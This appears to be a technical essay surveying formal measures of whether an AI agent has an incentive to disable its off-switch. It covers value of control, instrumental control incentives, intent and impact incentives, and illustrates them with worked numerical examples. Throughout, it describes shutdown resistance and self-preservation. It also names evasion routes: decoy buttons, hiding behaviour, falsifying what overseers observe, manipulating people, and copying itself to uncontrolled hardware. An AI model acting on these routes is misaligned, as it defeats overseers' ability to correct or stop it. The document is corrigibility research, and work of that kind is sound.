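A nested counterfactual is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, avoid this problem by dividing the treatment into parts. In their smoking example, they assume that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still suffer the other harms of smoking. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could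 therefore measure the nested counterfactual.

Disabling a switch similarly has two parts, the effort it takes and the change it makes to the switch. For the agent with $c=1$, engineers could install a dummy switch, so that the agent spends effort disabling it while the real switch keeps working. The agent's average utility would then be 5. For the agent with $c=6$, they could disable the switch themselves while the agent works, and its average utility would be 10. These trials would measure the incentive without anyone needing to know what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had decided differently.

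The agent must not learn of the change before it chooses, since the definition keeps its policy fixed. Robins and colleagues note a similar condition in a hypothetical drug study, where patients must decide whether to take a medicine before they hear that a clinic will be available to treat its side effects. The dummy's only effect on the agent's utility must also be the loss from disabling it.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

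Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. "Admits" has the same meaning here as it does for value of control. The off-switch meets the criterion because of the path $D \to S \to$ reward. The variable can also be the utility node at the end of the path, so the agent can have an incentive over the cost of disabling too.

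The criterion doesn't use the minimal reduction, which only removes arrows into the decision. A path that starts at the decision can't include such an arrow without forming a loop.

In the system that recommends posts, the only variables on a path from the decision to utility are the user's clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. The user's earlier opinions are not on such a path, so this criterion excludes them, although the criterion for value of control included them.

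The proof of soundness shows that without such a path there can be no incentive. For the switch, it runs as follows.

1. If no directed path goes from $D$ through $S$ to utility, then either no path leads from $D$ to $S$ or no path leads from $S$ to utility. If both existed, joining them would give a path through $S$.
2. Suppose no path leads from $D$ to $S$. For any setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables, the switch has the same value under every decision, so $S_d(\varepsilon) = S(\varepsilon)$. Forcing it to the value it already has changes nothing, and $\mathcal{U}_{S_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.
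3. Suppose instead that no path leads from $S$ to utility. Forcing the switch to any value leaves every utility node as it was, so again $\mathcal{U}_{S_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.
4. The two utilities are therefore equal for every setting of the background variables, and so are their averages. This is true of any policy, including the optimal ones, so there is no incentive.

To prove that the criterion is complete, we show that any graph with such a path has some model in which the incentive exists. Let the decision $D$ be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let every other variable be 0. Total utility then equals $D$, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields utility 1. If $X$ instead took the value it has under $d=0$, the variables after it on the path would copy that 0 and utility would be 0. In the off-switch graph, where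 1 means disabling the switch, this model describes an agent that disables its switch without losing any utility and would otherwise certainly be shut down.

A variable on such a path may still lack the incentive in a particular model. This happens if a working agent is never shut down, because disabling the switch then changes nothing. It also happens if running to the end is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, independently of $B$, and shutdown is worth 0. The switch then affects the payoff in every case, but gains and losses cancel on average.

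Carey extends the definition and the criterion to groups of variables, which helps when an agent has backups. Suppose an agent keeps running as long as either of two power lines stays on. It can protect both lines from being cut by giving up 1 unit of utility. If it worked without protecting them, the overseer would cut both with probability 0.4. The agent chooses to protect the lines. Exposing just one of them to that risk again would not lower its utility, because the other would keep it running. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the pair but not over either line alone.

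*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a training method of the same name, which rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it can have an incentive to control the next state and the two rewards for that step, but not later states. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, trained to maximize reward over all the steps, can also have an incentive to control every later state. If an off-switch operates only in one of those later states, only the ordinary agent's diagram has a path through the switch.

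The result also depends on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, the future state lies on a path from decision to utility. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, and its utility is the estimate, the future state is a side effect. The program behaves the same way in both cases but meets the criterion in only the first diagram. For an off-switch that forms part of the future state, the result would also depend on this choice of agent and utility.

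The agent that disables its switch only because the switch draws power has no instrumental control incentive over it, because its reward doesn't depend on $S$, but it still disables the switch. Carey and colleagues make a related point about proxies, warning that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if an incentive over another leads to the same decisions.

### Direction, size and the cost of acting

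The definition requires only that two expected utilities differ, so having the incentive doesn't show which value of the switch the agent would prefer. Suppose running to the end is worth −10 and shutdown is worth 0. The agent works and gets −6, because the switch sometimes stops it. If it still worked but the switch behaved as if disabled, it would get −10. The agent has an instrumental control incentive, but it benefits from having a functioning switch. The agent with $c=6$ in the original example also works and has the incentive, but it would gain 4 if someone disabled its switch.

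Keeping the sign of the difference would distinguish these two agents, but it wouldn't identify the one that resists shutdown. Changing the switch to what it would be under the other choice lowers utility by 4 both for the agent that wants to be stopped and for the agent with $c=1$, which disables its switch to keep running. In both cases the agent's own choice gives the switch setting with higher utility, and the sign doesn't indicate whether that setting is on or off.

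The definition also sets no minimum size for an incentive. If the chance of shutdown were one in a million, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.00001 to the agent before costs, but this would still count as an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results can't compare the strength of different incentives, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. In a fully specified model, one can calculate the difference between the two sides of the definition. The size of this difference is $pv = 4$ for any reachable switch in the running example.

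That number doesn't depend on $c$, because the cost of disabling reaches utility by a path that avoids the switch. The full effect of disabling the switch instead of working is

$$(10-c) - 6 = 4 - c.$$

The agent gains 4 through the switch and loses $c$ directly from the decision. It acts on the sum, which is 3 when $c=1$ and −2 when $c=6$, while the incentive reflects only the 4. Raising $c$ from 1 to 6 therefore stops the agent from disabling its switch but leaves the incentive in place. An overseer who knows only that the incentive exists can't tell whether the agent will disable its switch.

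## Which of the two measures predicts resistance

An agent resists when a lower chance of shutdown is worth more to it than the price of getting one. In the running example, the gain from disabling the switch instead of working is

$$(v-c) - (1-p)v = pv - c,$$

so, ties aside, the agent disables its switch exactly when $pv > c$. As long as $c$ isn't negative, staying on is all the agent gains by disabling the switch, so this is resistance and not incidental interference. If a disabled switch still shuts the agent down with probability $q$, the agent gets a smaller reduction in risk for the same price, and the condition becomes $(p-q)v > c$.

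Neither measure includes this comparison. The table shows both measures and what the agent does in six versions of the example, all with $p = 0.4$. In the last two, $c$ is above 0.

| Version | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch out of reach | 4 | no | no |
| $c=0$ | 0 | yes | yes |
| $c=1$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| $c=6$ | 4 | yes | no |
| shutdown also worth 10 | 0 | no | no |
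| shutdown worth 10, running worth 0 | 6 | yes | no |

When shutdown is also worth 10, the switch doesn't affect what the agent gets, so the agent has neither a positive value of control nor an instrumental control incentive. When shutdown is worth 10 and running is worth 0, working yields $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ and disabling yields $-c$. If the agent could set the switch, it would turn itself off and get 10, so its value of control is $10 - 4 = 6$. It also has an instrumental control incentive, because if it worked while the switch behaved as if disabled, it would get 0 instead of 4.

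Value of control predicts resistance poorly. The agent with the highest value would like to be shut down. Low values aren't a reliable sign of resistance either. The two agents that resist have values of 0 and 1, but the agent that is indifferent to shutdown also has a value of 0. The instrumental control incentive is a better predictor. Every agent that resists has it, but so do two agents that don't resist.

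### Value of control before and after the action appears

A match does appear if we calculate value of control twice, once for an agent that can only work and once for an agent that can also disable its switch. With working as the only option, control over the switch is worth $pv$. With disabling available as well, it is worth $\min(c, pv)$. The fall is

$$pv - \min(c,\, pv) = \max(0,\, pv - c),$$

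which is positive exactly when the agent resists. Down the rows of the table, the falls are 0, 4, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The formula follows from the definitions, but it is not a published measure.

The subtraction works because the new action helps only an agent that lacks control. An agent that can already set the switch without losing utility has no use for a way of disabling it that loses utility, so its best expected utility stays the same. Without control, the agent's best expected utility rises by the value of the new action, so the difference between the two expected utilities shrinks by that amount.

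The agent's gain from the new action does not by itself distinguish resistance from incidental interference, although it would be a simpler measure. The agent that disables its switch to save power gains 1 by doing so. It would gain the same 1 if it had full control over the switch, so its value of control is 0 before and after and does not fall.

The fall in the value of control also correctly predicts resistance from the agent that has a fault with probability 0.2, whose ideal switch would respond only to faults. With a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, this agent gets 3.6 by working and 5 by disabling it, and its value of control drops from 4.4 to 3. The agent resists even though the resulting switch is worse for it than its ideal one.

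The match between a fall in value of control and resistance has two limits. First, disabling the switch may both save power and protect a reward of 10, and either reason would be enough for the agent to do it. Value of control then falls from 4 to 0, but whether the action counts as resistance depends on a more precise test of intent. Second, the match holds only for agents that prefer to keep running. Value of control also falls when an agent that prefers shutdown acquires an easy way to bring it about.

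### Incentives and regrets

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches the comparison between $pv$ and $c$ by a different argument. Clark argues that the standing possibility of human intervention reduces what an agent can expect to achieve, for a very wide range of goals. The reduction is the probability of an intervention multiplied by the loss if one occurs, which in the example is $pv = 4$. An agent that prefers to run bears this expected loss whether or not it can do anything about it. Clark says that the agent has an incentive if some available action would reduce the risk by enough to justify the action's cost, and only a "regret" if there is no such action.

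By this division, the agent whose switch is out of reach and the agent with $c=6$ have regrets, and the agents with $c=0$ and $c=1$ have incentives. This matches the agents' behavior but conflicts with Everitt and colleagues' terminology, in which the agent with $c=6$ has an instrumental control incentive. Later in the paper, Clark also uses "incentive" more loosely, to mean any preference for a world where humans have less veto power, other things being equal. In that sense, even the agent whose switch is out of reach has an incentive.

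Clark's formula for whether an action is worthwhile allows for attempts that fail. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability $a$ and removes the whole risk. With probability $b$ it provokes a shutdown that costs the agent $L$, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. In the notation of the example, the agent's net gain is

$$a\,pv - c - b(L - pv).$$

If attempts always succeed, this is $pv - c$. Now let $c = 1$ and $L = 10$, and suppose that every failed attempt gets the agent shut down, so that $b = 1 - a$. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the net gain is $3.2 - 1 - 1.2 = 1$, and the agent tries. With a 50 per cent chance, it is $2 - 1 - 3 = -2$, and the agent works. The agent breaks even at 70 per cent. Overseers who catch tampering can therefore deter an agent that the direct cost alone would not deter. Clark points out that a severe response has no effect on an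 agent that is confident of success, and suggests that hardening the system against successful attempts matters more.

The argument covers only agents that expect no benefit from being corrected. Suppose the switch stops the agent exactly when the fault is present. Working then yields 8 and disabling the switch yields $6-c$, so the agent leaves the switch alone even if $c=0$. It has no incentive or regret in Clark's sense. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because 6 differs from 8, so that measure gives another false alarm.

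### Graphs and particular models

*Agent Incentives* introduces the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, restricted to variables that the agent can influence. This description is correct for graphs. A graph admits the incentive only if it has a directed path from the decision through the switch to utility. The minimal reduction never removes an arrow from such a path, so the part from the switch to utility remains, and the graph also admits positive value of control. However, a graph can admit positive value of control without admitting the incentive, as the locked room shows.

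The description fails for some models. At $c=0$, the agent has the incentive but its value of control is zero. This can happen because a model that establishes one measure for a graph need not establish the other. For example, in the model used to prove the incentive's criterion complete, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over every variable on the path but would gain nothing from controlling any of them, because it already gets the highest possible utility by choosing 1.

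A value of control of zero therefore doesn't show that the switch is safe. The absence of any path from the decision through the switch to utility is much better evidence. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to interfere with the switch for the sake of what the switch does, whatever numbers are attached to the graph. Apart from exact ties, the same is true if a path exists but the particular model has no instrumental control incentive. If the agent's choice would be just as good without its effect on the switch, that effect isn't why the agent made it.

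This covers only the routes in the diagram. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, lists others that a designer could easily omit. An agent might hide behaviour that would make people want to stop it, argue misleadingly against stopping it, enlist other agents to block the button, or build a decoy. Clark adds "bypass", in which the agent copies itself to hardware that the overseers don't control, so the original switch still works but doesn't stop the copy.

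We can conclude much less when the incentive is present. The agent may lose more than it gains by disabling the off-switch, or it may prefer to be shut down, as in the table. It may also be reducing the chance of shutdown in a way nobody minds. Clark describes a diagram in which the agent's policy determines its conduct, overseers observe the conduct and decide whether to intervene, and their decision affects the agent's utility. The agent can make intervention less likely by behaving well, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over what the overseers observe. Adding an arrow that lets the agent falsify their observations doesn't change this result, because the diagram already met the criterion.

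Clark proposes cutting the path through the agent's real conduct and asking whether the agent could still benefit from influencing what the overseers see. If it could, it has an incentive to deceive them. If the agent can influence them only by what it actually does, Clark calls the result trust. The definition of resistance used so far is also too broad to make this distinction. It includes an agent that works carefully so that nobody will want to stop it, because that agent chooses an action that lowers the chance of shutdown for that reason.

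### Fixed actions and new ones

If the agent's actions are fixed and the diagram includes all of them, the instrumental control incentive is the better screen. It identifies both agents in the table that resist, with two false alarms. Treating any positive value of control as a warning would produce three false alarms and miss the agent with $c=0$. Missing that agent is more serious than a false alarm, since it can disable its switch without losing anything. Once the incentive has identified an agent, one can estimate $p$, $v$ and $c$ to find out whether it would resist.

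Value of control is more useful when the agent may acquire new actions. Suppose it discovers another way of setting the switch, which works perfectly and costs $k$. It will use this method if $k$ is less than its value of control, which is the fee it would pay the wizard. The agent outside the locked room and the agent with $c=6$ will both use any such method that costs less than 4. At present, the lock keeps the first from resisting and the cost keeps the second from doing so. The agent with $c=1$ will switch to the new method only if it costs less than 1, and the agent with $c=0$ gains nothing from it.

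So a low value of control can mean either that the switch already suits the agent's goals or that, as at $c=0$, the agent already controls the switch. It is safest to treat the value of control as the most utility the agent would give up for an additional way to control the switch, and to use the instrumental control incentive to learn about the ways it already has.

The cost $c$ of an existing method can also fall. Thornley considers two kinds of reason an agent might have for not interfering with its button, and both correspond to part of $c$. "Resource-preserving reasons" are the time, energy and computation that interference would use up. "Terminal reasons" are a dislike of interference itself, which designers might try to train into the agent. Thornley doubts that designers can rely on either.

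The doubt about resources rests on a theorem connecting resistance to patience. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. Now suppose it will be shut down at the next step unless it spends the present step preventing that. It can either discover 50 facts now and then stop, or prevent the shutdown and discover none now and 101 at the next step. An agent willing to make the first trade will also prevent the shutdown, provided it is indifferent between stopping after 50 facts and stopping one step later without having discovered any more.

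A more patient agent will accept a higher cost to disable its off-switch. In the off-switch example, suppose the reward for running to the end arrives late and an impatient agent counts it at half its value. Then $pv$ is 2, and a disabling cost of 3 is enough to deter the agent. For a fully patient agent, $pv$ is 4, and the same cost is too low. Thornley concludes that this approach depends on whether people can keep the actual costs of interference above what a usefully patient agent will accept.

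Trained aversion may be too narrow or too weak. An agent penalized for blocking the button may learn to dislike only that method, so $c$ would be high for blocking and close to zero for a decoy button. A $c$ of 6 deters the agent while running is worth 10 and $pv$ is 4, but not if deployment offers it something worth 100, which raises $pv$ to 40. In either case the agent could behave perfectly in testing, although the instrumental control incentive would be present in testing just as in deployment. The size of $pv$ shows how large $c$ needs to be.

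*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this line of argument assumes too much about the agent. In its enriched version of Thornley's set-up, a human can ask the agent to shut down before it acts. The request is evidence that continuing to run could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about disasters should lower its estimate of the value of running. In the example, a request that reduces the expected value of running from 10 to 2 would reduce $pv$ from 4 to 0.8, and the agent with $c=1$ would stop resisting. This effect depends on the agent caring about the outcomes that worry the human. The paper argues that arguments for catastrophic resistance need to defend the assumption that the agent wouldn't care about them.

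### Agents that cause their own shutdown

So far resistance has meant keeping the switch from working. In Thornley's set-up, the agent can also try to cause its own shutdown. The chance of a press is $g$ if the agent leaves the button alone, a lower $f$ if it tries to prevent the pressing, and a higher $h$ if it tries to cause it. Let $U$ be the agent's expected utility if the button stays unpressed and $P$ its expected utility if someone presses it. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the gains over leaving the button alone are

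$$\text{prevent: } (g-f)(U-P) - c, \qquad \text{cause: } (h-g)(P-U) - k,$$

where $c$ and $k$ are the costs of the two kinds of interference. If both are zero, any preference about the button leads to interference in one direction or the other, which is Thornley's theorem again. Thornley's proof doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

The agent in the last row of the table has $U=0$, $P=10$ and $g=0.4$. If it can press its own button with certainty, it does so whenever $k$ is below 6. Adding this action lowers its value of control from 6 to $\min(k, 6)$, just as gaining a way to stay on lowers the value of control for another agent. The drop measures how much the agent gains by influencing its switch, but only the payoffs show whether it gains by staying on or by being switched off.

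When interference requires no sacrifice, an agent stays out of both categories only if it is indifferent, and Thornley argues that useful agents will rarely be indifferent. Suppose the fact-finding agent may live a short or a long life and may discover from zero to five facts in either. It prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and its preferences are complete, meaning that it never finds two options incomparable. It can then be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life. Designers would have to aim for the special case in the table where shutdown and running are both worth 10.

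Researchers disagree about whether causing shutdown should count as a failure. Thornley requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause its shutdown button being pressed, since both challenge human control over it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) likewise lists having no incentive to shut itself down as a separate criterion for an agent. Nayebi's proposed scoring rule penalizes an agent as much for switching itself off as for acting without waiting for the human.

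*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the second half of Thornley's requirement, on the grounds that there is no reason to assume an agent would be wrong to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes both demands conditional on the instruction. The agent must never block shutdown when told to shut down, and never cause it when told to continue. This still forbids the case that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* would allow, in which the agent notices a danger that the human has missed.

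Neither measure distinguishes an incentive to prevent shutdown from an incentive to cause it. This is an advantage for someone who accepts Thornley's full requirement, because the agent in the last row is then a concern and both measures flag it. For someone who objects only to preventing shutdown, the same result is a false alarm.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building that agent on purpose. Its only final goal would be to be shut down, and obstacles would keep it from reaching that goal until it had done useful work. For example, the button could be in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An agent that can't break the lock works in exchange for access, and an agent that learns to hack uses the skill to turn itself off. In terms of the earlier example, $k$ starts above 6, and the dangerous ability lowers it. The design includes a high value of control because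 that makes the agent use the ability on the switch.

The main objection is that such an agent might manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, because the designers can restart the system with different obstacles. They also suggest shutting down misbehaving agents slowly, by cutting computing power until the agent is nearly off but can do nothing to hurry the process. Misbehaving would then be a worse way for the agent to reach its goal than doing the task. The reply is plausible for a system that produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, but less so for one that could do lasting damage before anyone shuts it down. Goldstein and Robinson also leave open whether suitable obstacles exist for superintelligent agents.

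An agent that prefers to be shut down may still interfere with some safeguards. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, and that an agent seeking only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against a permanent one. Conitzer, who proposes shutdown as the primary goal and useful work as the fallback, worries that an agent able to turn itself off might delay while it arranged the world to make sure the shutdown succeeded. It might also create other AI systems to confirm that it had really stopped. Conitzer's partial answer is to put a fast and simple shutdown button just outside a deliberately weak enclosure, so that an agent with any worrying ability could reach the button immediately.

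Training could also reverse the agent's preference. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose human overseer wants it to shut down, and which comes to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves. Such an agent may do best by staying on and collecting the reward for those steps indefinitely. Its designers would place it in the last row of the table, but the agent would value running more than shutdown, and it would disable its switch whenever the difference in value, multiplied by $p$, exceeded $c$.

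## Intention and side effects

The instrumental control incentive is the same for the agent with $c=1$, which disables its off-switch, and the agent with $c=6$, which leaves it alone. Definitions of intent distinguish the two agents by whether influence over the switch is the reason the agent prefers its choice to a particular alternative.

These definitions come from research on moral responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple test. Under this test, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. The test fails when a person has two reasons to act, either of which would be enough. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. He would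 still plant it if it could affect only one of them, so the test implies that he intends neither death.

Their solution is to consider groups of variables. Someone intends to affect a group if some other action would be at least as good for them, provided that every variable in the group still turned out as it does under the action they chose. The group must also be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would be enough. Otherwise one could add any by-product of the action to the group. If Rufus and Sibella were both going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both deaths.

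### Additive and subtractive intent

Carey calls this additive intent, because it gives the alternative an advantage that only the chosen policy had. Carey also defines subtractive intent, which takes that advantage away from the chosen policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the agent's policy, $\pi'$ an alternative with lower expected utility, and $Z$ a group of variables. The two conditions are

$$\text{additive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}], \qquad \text{subtractive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}].$$

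In each case the agent intends to influence every variable in $Z$ if $Z$ is a minimal group that satisfies the condition.

At $c=1$, the agent gets 9 by disabling the switch and would get 6 by working. If it worked but the switch behaved as if disabled, it would get 10. This is at least 9, so the agent has additive intent to influence the switch. If it chose to disable the switch but the switch behaved as if it hadn't, it would get 5. This is at most 6, so it also has subtractive intent.

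At $c=6$, the agent gets 6 by working and would get 4 by disabling the switch. Disabling it while the switch behaved as usual would yield 0, which is below 6. Working while the switch behaved as if disabled would yield 10, which is above 4. Neither condition holds, so the agent doesn't intend to influence its switch. It intends to avoid the cost, since disabling the switch would yield 10 rather than 6 if it cost nothing.

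The instrumental control incentive requires only that 5 differ from 9, or 10 from 6, whereas subtractive intent requires the chosen policy to lose its whole advantage over the alternative. In the running example, both conditions hold for the switch alone exactly when the rest of the choice's effect is zero or negative, because the switch then accounts for the whole advantage. This is true of disabling at $c=1$, where the rest is −1, but not of working at $c=6$, where the rest is 6.

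The graph can't make this distinction. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) that intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. Distinguishing the agent with $c=1$ from the agent with $c=6$ requires the numerical values.

### Several reasons and several alternatives

The previous section left open the case of an agent that disables its switch both to save power and to protect a reward of 10. If the power saving is worth 1, disabling yields 11 and working yields 6. Working would yield 10 if the switch were guaranteed to stay on, and 7 if only the power saving were guaranteed. Working matches the 11 from disabling only when both are guaranteed, so the agent intends to influence both. Its action therefore counts as resistance, even though saving power alone would have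 been enough reason to disable the switch.

The definition doesn't weigh the agent's reasons against each other. Suppose the chance of shutdown were one in a million. Even if the power saving were guaranteed, leaving the switch working would still be worth 0.00001 less than disabling it, so the switch would remain in the group and the agent would count as intending to influence it.

Additive and subtractive intent can disagree when effects interact. An earlier section described an agent that can either sit idle, for a utility of 0, or disable its switch and then work. It gains 10 only if it both works and stays on, and it loses 1 by disabling the switch, so the second option gives it 9. An idle agent would match that only if the work and staying on were both guaranteed, so the agent has additive intent to influence both. It has subtractive intent over the work, because without the work, disabling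 the switch would leave it with −1, which is worse than idling. It has no subtractive intent over the switch, because without the effect on the switch it would still get 5, which is better than idling. Additive intent seems the better guide here, because if the agent could also work without touching its switch, it would get 6 by doing so and would still prefer to disable the switch and get 9.

Intent also depends on which alternatives an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who can fund a programme supporting 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund one supporting 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic supported is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the programme with 5 schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to help both schools and clinics. If the comparison includes the other programme,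 he intends to help only schools, because he would switch to that programme if it also supported 5 schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst choose the reference set of alternatives, and suggest that doing nothing is often a natural choice.

For an off-switch, the natural comparison is with leaving the switch alone. Suppose the agent with $c=1$ could instead block the shutdown button, which works equally well but carries a penalty of 2. Relative to blocking the button, the agent disables the switch only because the penalty is smaller, so it has no intent over the switch itself. Carey's definition for a set of alternatives requires intent relative to every alternative, so adding a second method of resistance to the set would remove the intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition uses the best alternative in the set once the guarantee is in place. Here the best alternative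 is to work, so their definition still finds intent.

### The intended outcome and the agent's beliefs

An agent can intend to influence its switch without resisting shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, running is worth 0 and disabling the switch costs 1. The agent then works, which gets it 4, instead of disabling the switch, which would get it −1. Disabling would be as good as working only if the switch still behaved as it does when the agent works and the cost disappeared, so the agent intends to influence both the switch and the cost.

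Ward and colleagues add the missing direction by defining intent over outcomes. Their guarantee holds only for certain settings of the background variables, and this set must also be minimal. The agent that resists at $c=1$ intentionally keeps itself running when $B=1$, because the switch would otherwise have stopped it. When $B=0$, it would have kept running anyway, so it doesn't intentionally cause itself to keep running. The agent that prefers shutdown intentionally causes $S=0$ when $B=1$.

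Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition says that an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best one possible under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over that outcome. Their example is a system that recommends videos and benefits most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app on. The system intends only this outcome under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, although it can't make anyone fall asleep.

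Intent also depends on the agent's own model of the world. In a well-known example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally. Similarly, an agent might delete a background process to free memory without knowing that the process listens for shutdown commands. It does not intend to influence the switch, even if staying on turns out to benefit it. An agent that disables a dummy switch that it believes is real does intend to keep itself running, but a correct diagram shows no instrumental control incentive over the real switch if the agent can't reach it.

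Because an agent's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. If an agent with $c=1$ is certain to keep running, it will work instead of disabling its switch, because working then yields 10 and disabling yields 9. The agent has to know about the guarantee, whereas in the dummy-switch trial for the instrumental control incentive it must not know that the switch is a dummy. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition if the agent behaves optimally under every such guarantee and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

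They tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended the user to get help. The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming C-4 may have made the model recognize the instructions, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that nobody can switch it off could likewise change its behaviour for reasons other than the loss of its motive to resist shutdown.

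### Side effects and the impact incentive

In the earlier example of incidental interference, an agent gets a utility of 10 whether or not it runs to the end, and disables its switch only to save power worth 1. Suppose it saves the power by cutting off a circuit that also supplies the switch. The agent has zero value of control and no instrumental control incentive over the switch, because the switch doesn't affect its utility. It also doesn't intend to influence the switch, because cutting the power would still be better by 1 if the agent were certain to keep running.

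Ward and colleagues note that their definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. By that standard, an agent would have intended to disable its switch if it knew the switch was on the circuit, but not otherwise.

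Carey's impact incentive covers both of these agents. It compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline policy $\pi'$, using some measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $\tau$. There is an impact incentive on the switch if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(S_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon),\, S_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > \tau.$$

Let the baseline policy be working normally, and let the distance be 1 if the switch takes different values under the two policies and 0 otherwise. Cutting the power changes the switch exactly when $B=1$, so the expected distance is 0.4, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.4.

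| Agent | Instrumental control incentive | Intent over the switch | Impact incentive, relative to working |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=1$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $c=6$ | yes | no | no |
| saves power and protects its reward | yes | yes | yes |
| only saves power | no | no | yes |
| prefers shutdown, $c=1$ | yes | yes | no |

An impact incentive with intent over the switch indicates resistance in these cases, and an impact incentive without it indicates incidental interference.

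A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to that variable and from the decision to some utility node. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, it doesn't require a single path from the decision through the variable to utility. The two paths are both necessary. If the decision can't reach the switch, no policy can change the switch from its baseline value. If the decision can't reach utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so not every optimal policy changes the switch. To see that the two paths are sufficient, let every variable on them copy the decision, which is 0 or 1. The only optimal choice is then 1, which gives the switch a different value than a baseline of always choosing 0.

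The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is easy to meet. Any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable also admits an impact incentive on it, and so does any graph in which a useful action affects the variable as a side effect. If an agent's decision can affect its utility, the criterion rules out an impact incentive on the off-switch only when the decision cannot affect the switch.

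An agent's measured impact on its switch depends on the baseline. The agent with $c=6$ has no impact relative to working and an impact of 0.4 relative to disabling. The measured impact also depends on the choice of distance. Carey suggests comparing the probabilities of the variable's values under the two policies, because experiments can measure these without matching up individual runs. But if an agent rewires its switch to ignore $B$ and shut the agent down at random in 40 per cent of runs, the probability of shutdown is unchanged, so this comparison gives an impact of zero. The switch would still behave differently from the baseline in 48 per cent of runs, and it would no longer respond to anyone who wanted to stop the agent.

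Designers can use the same distance as a penalty. If the agent that saves power loses 5 for each run in which the switch differs from the baseline, cutting the power brings an average penalty of 2 and yields 9, so the agent leaves the circuit on. Its utility now depends on the switch, which gives it a new instrumental control incentive. Carey points out that this follows whenever designers penalize impact on a variable the agent can affect. Here the incentive is desirable, since the agent intends to keep its switch working.

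### Acting as if the incentive were there

The agent that cuts the power would still cut it if its off-switch were on another circuit. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman describe a more worrying case, in which an agent has no incentive to control a variable but behaves exactly as if it had one. They are responding to a proposal by Carey and colleagues for the system that recommends posts. Under this proposal, the system would earn reward for the clicks it predicts users would have made with their original opinions, so no path would lead from users' changed opinions to the system's utility.

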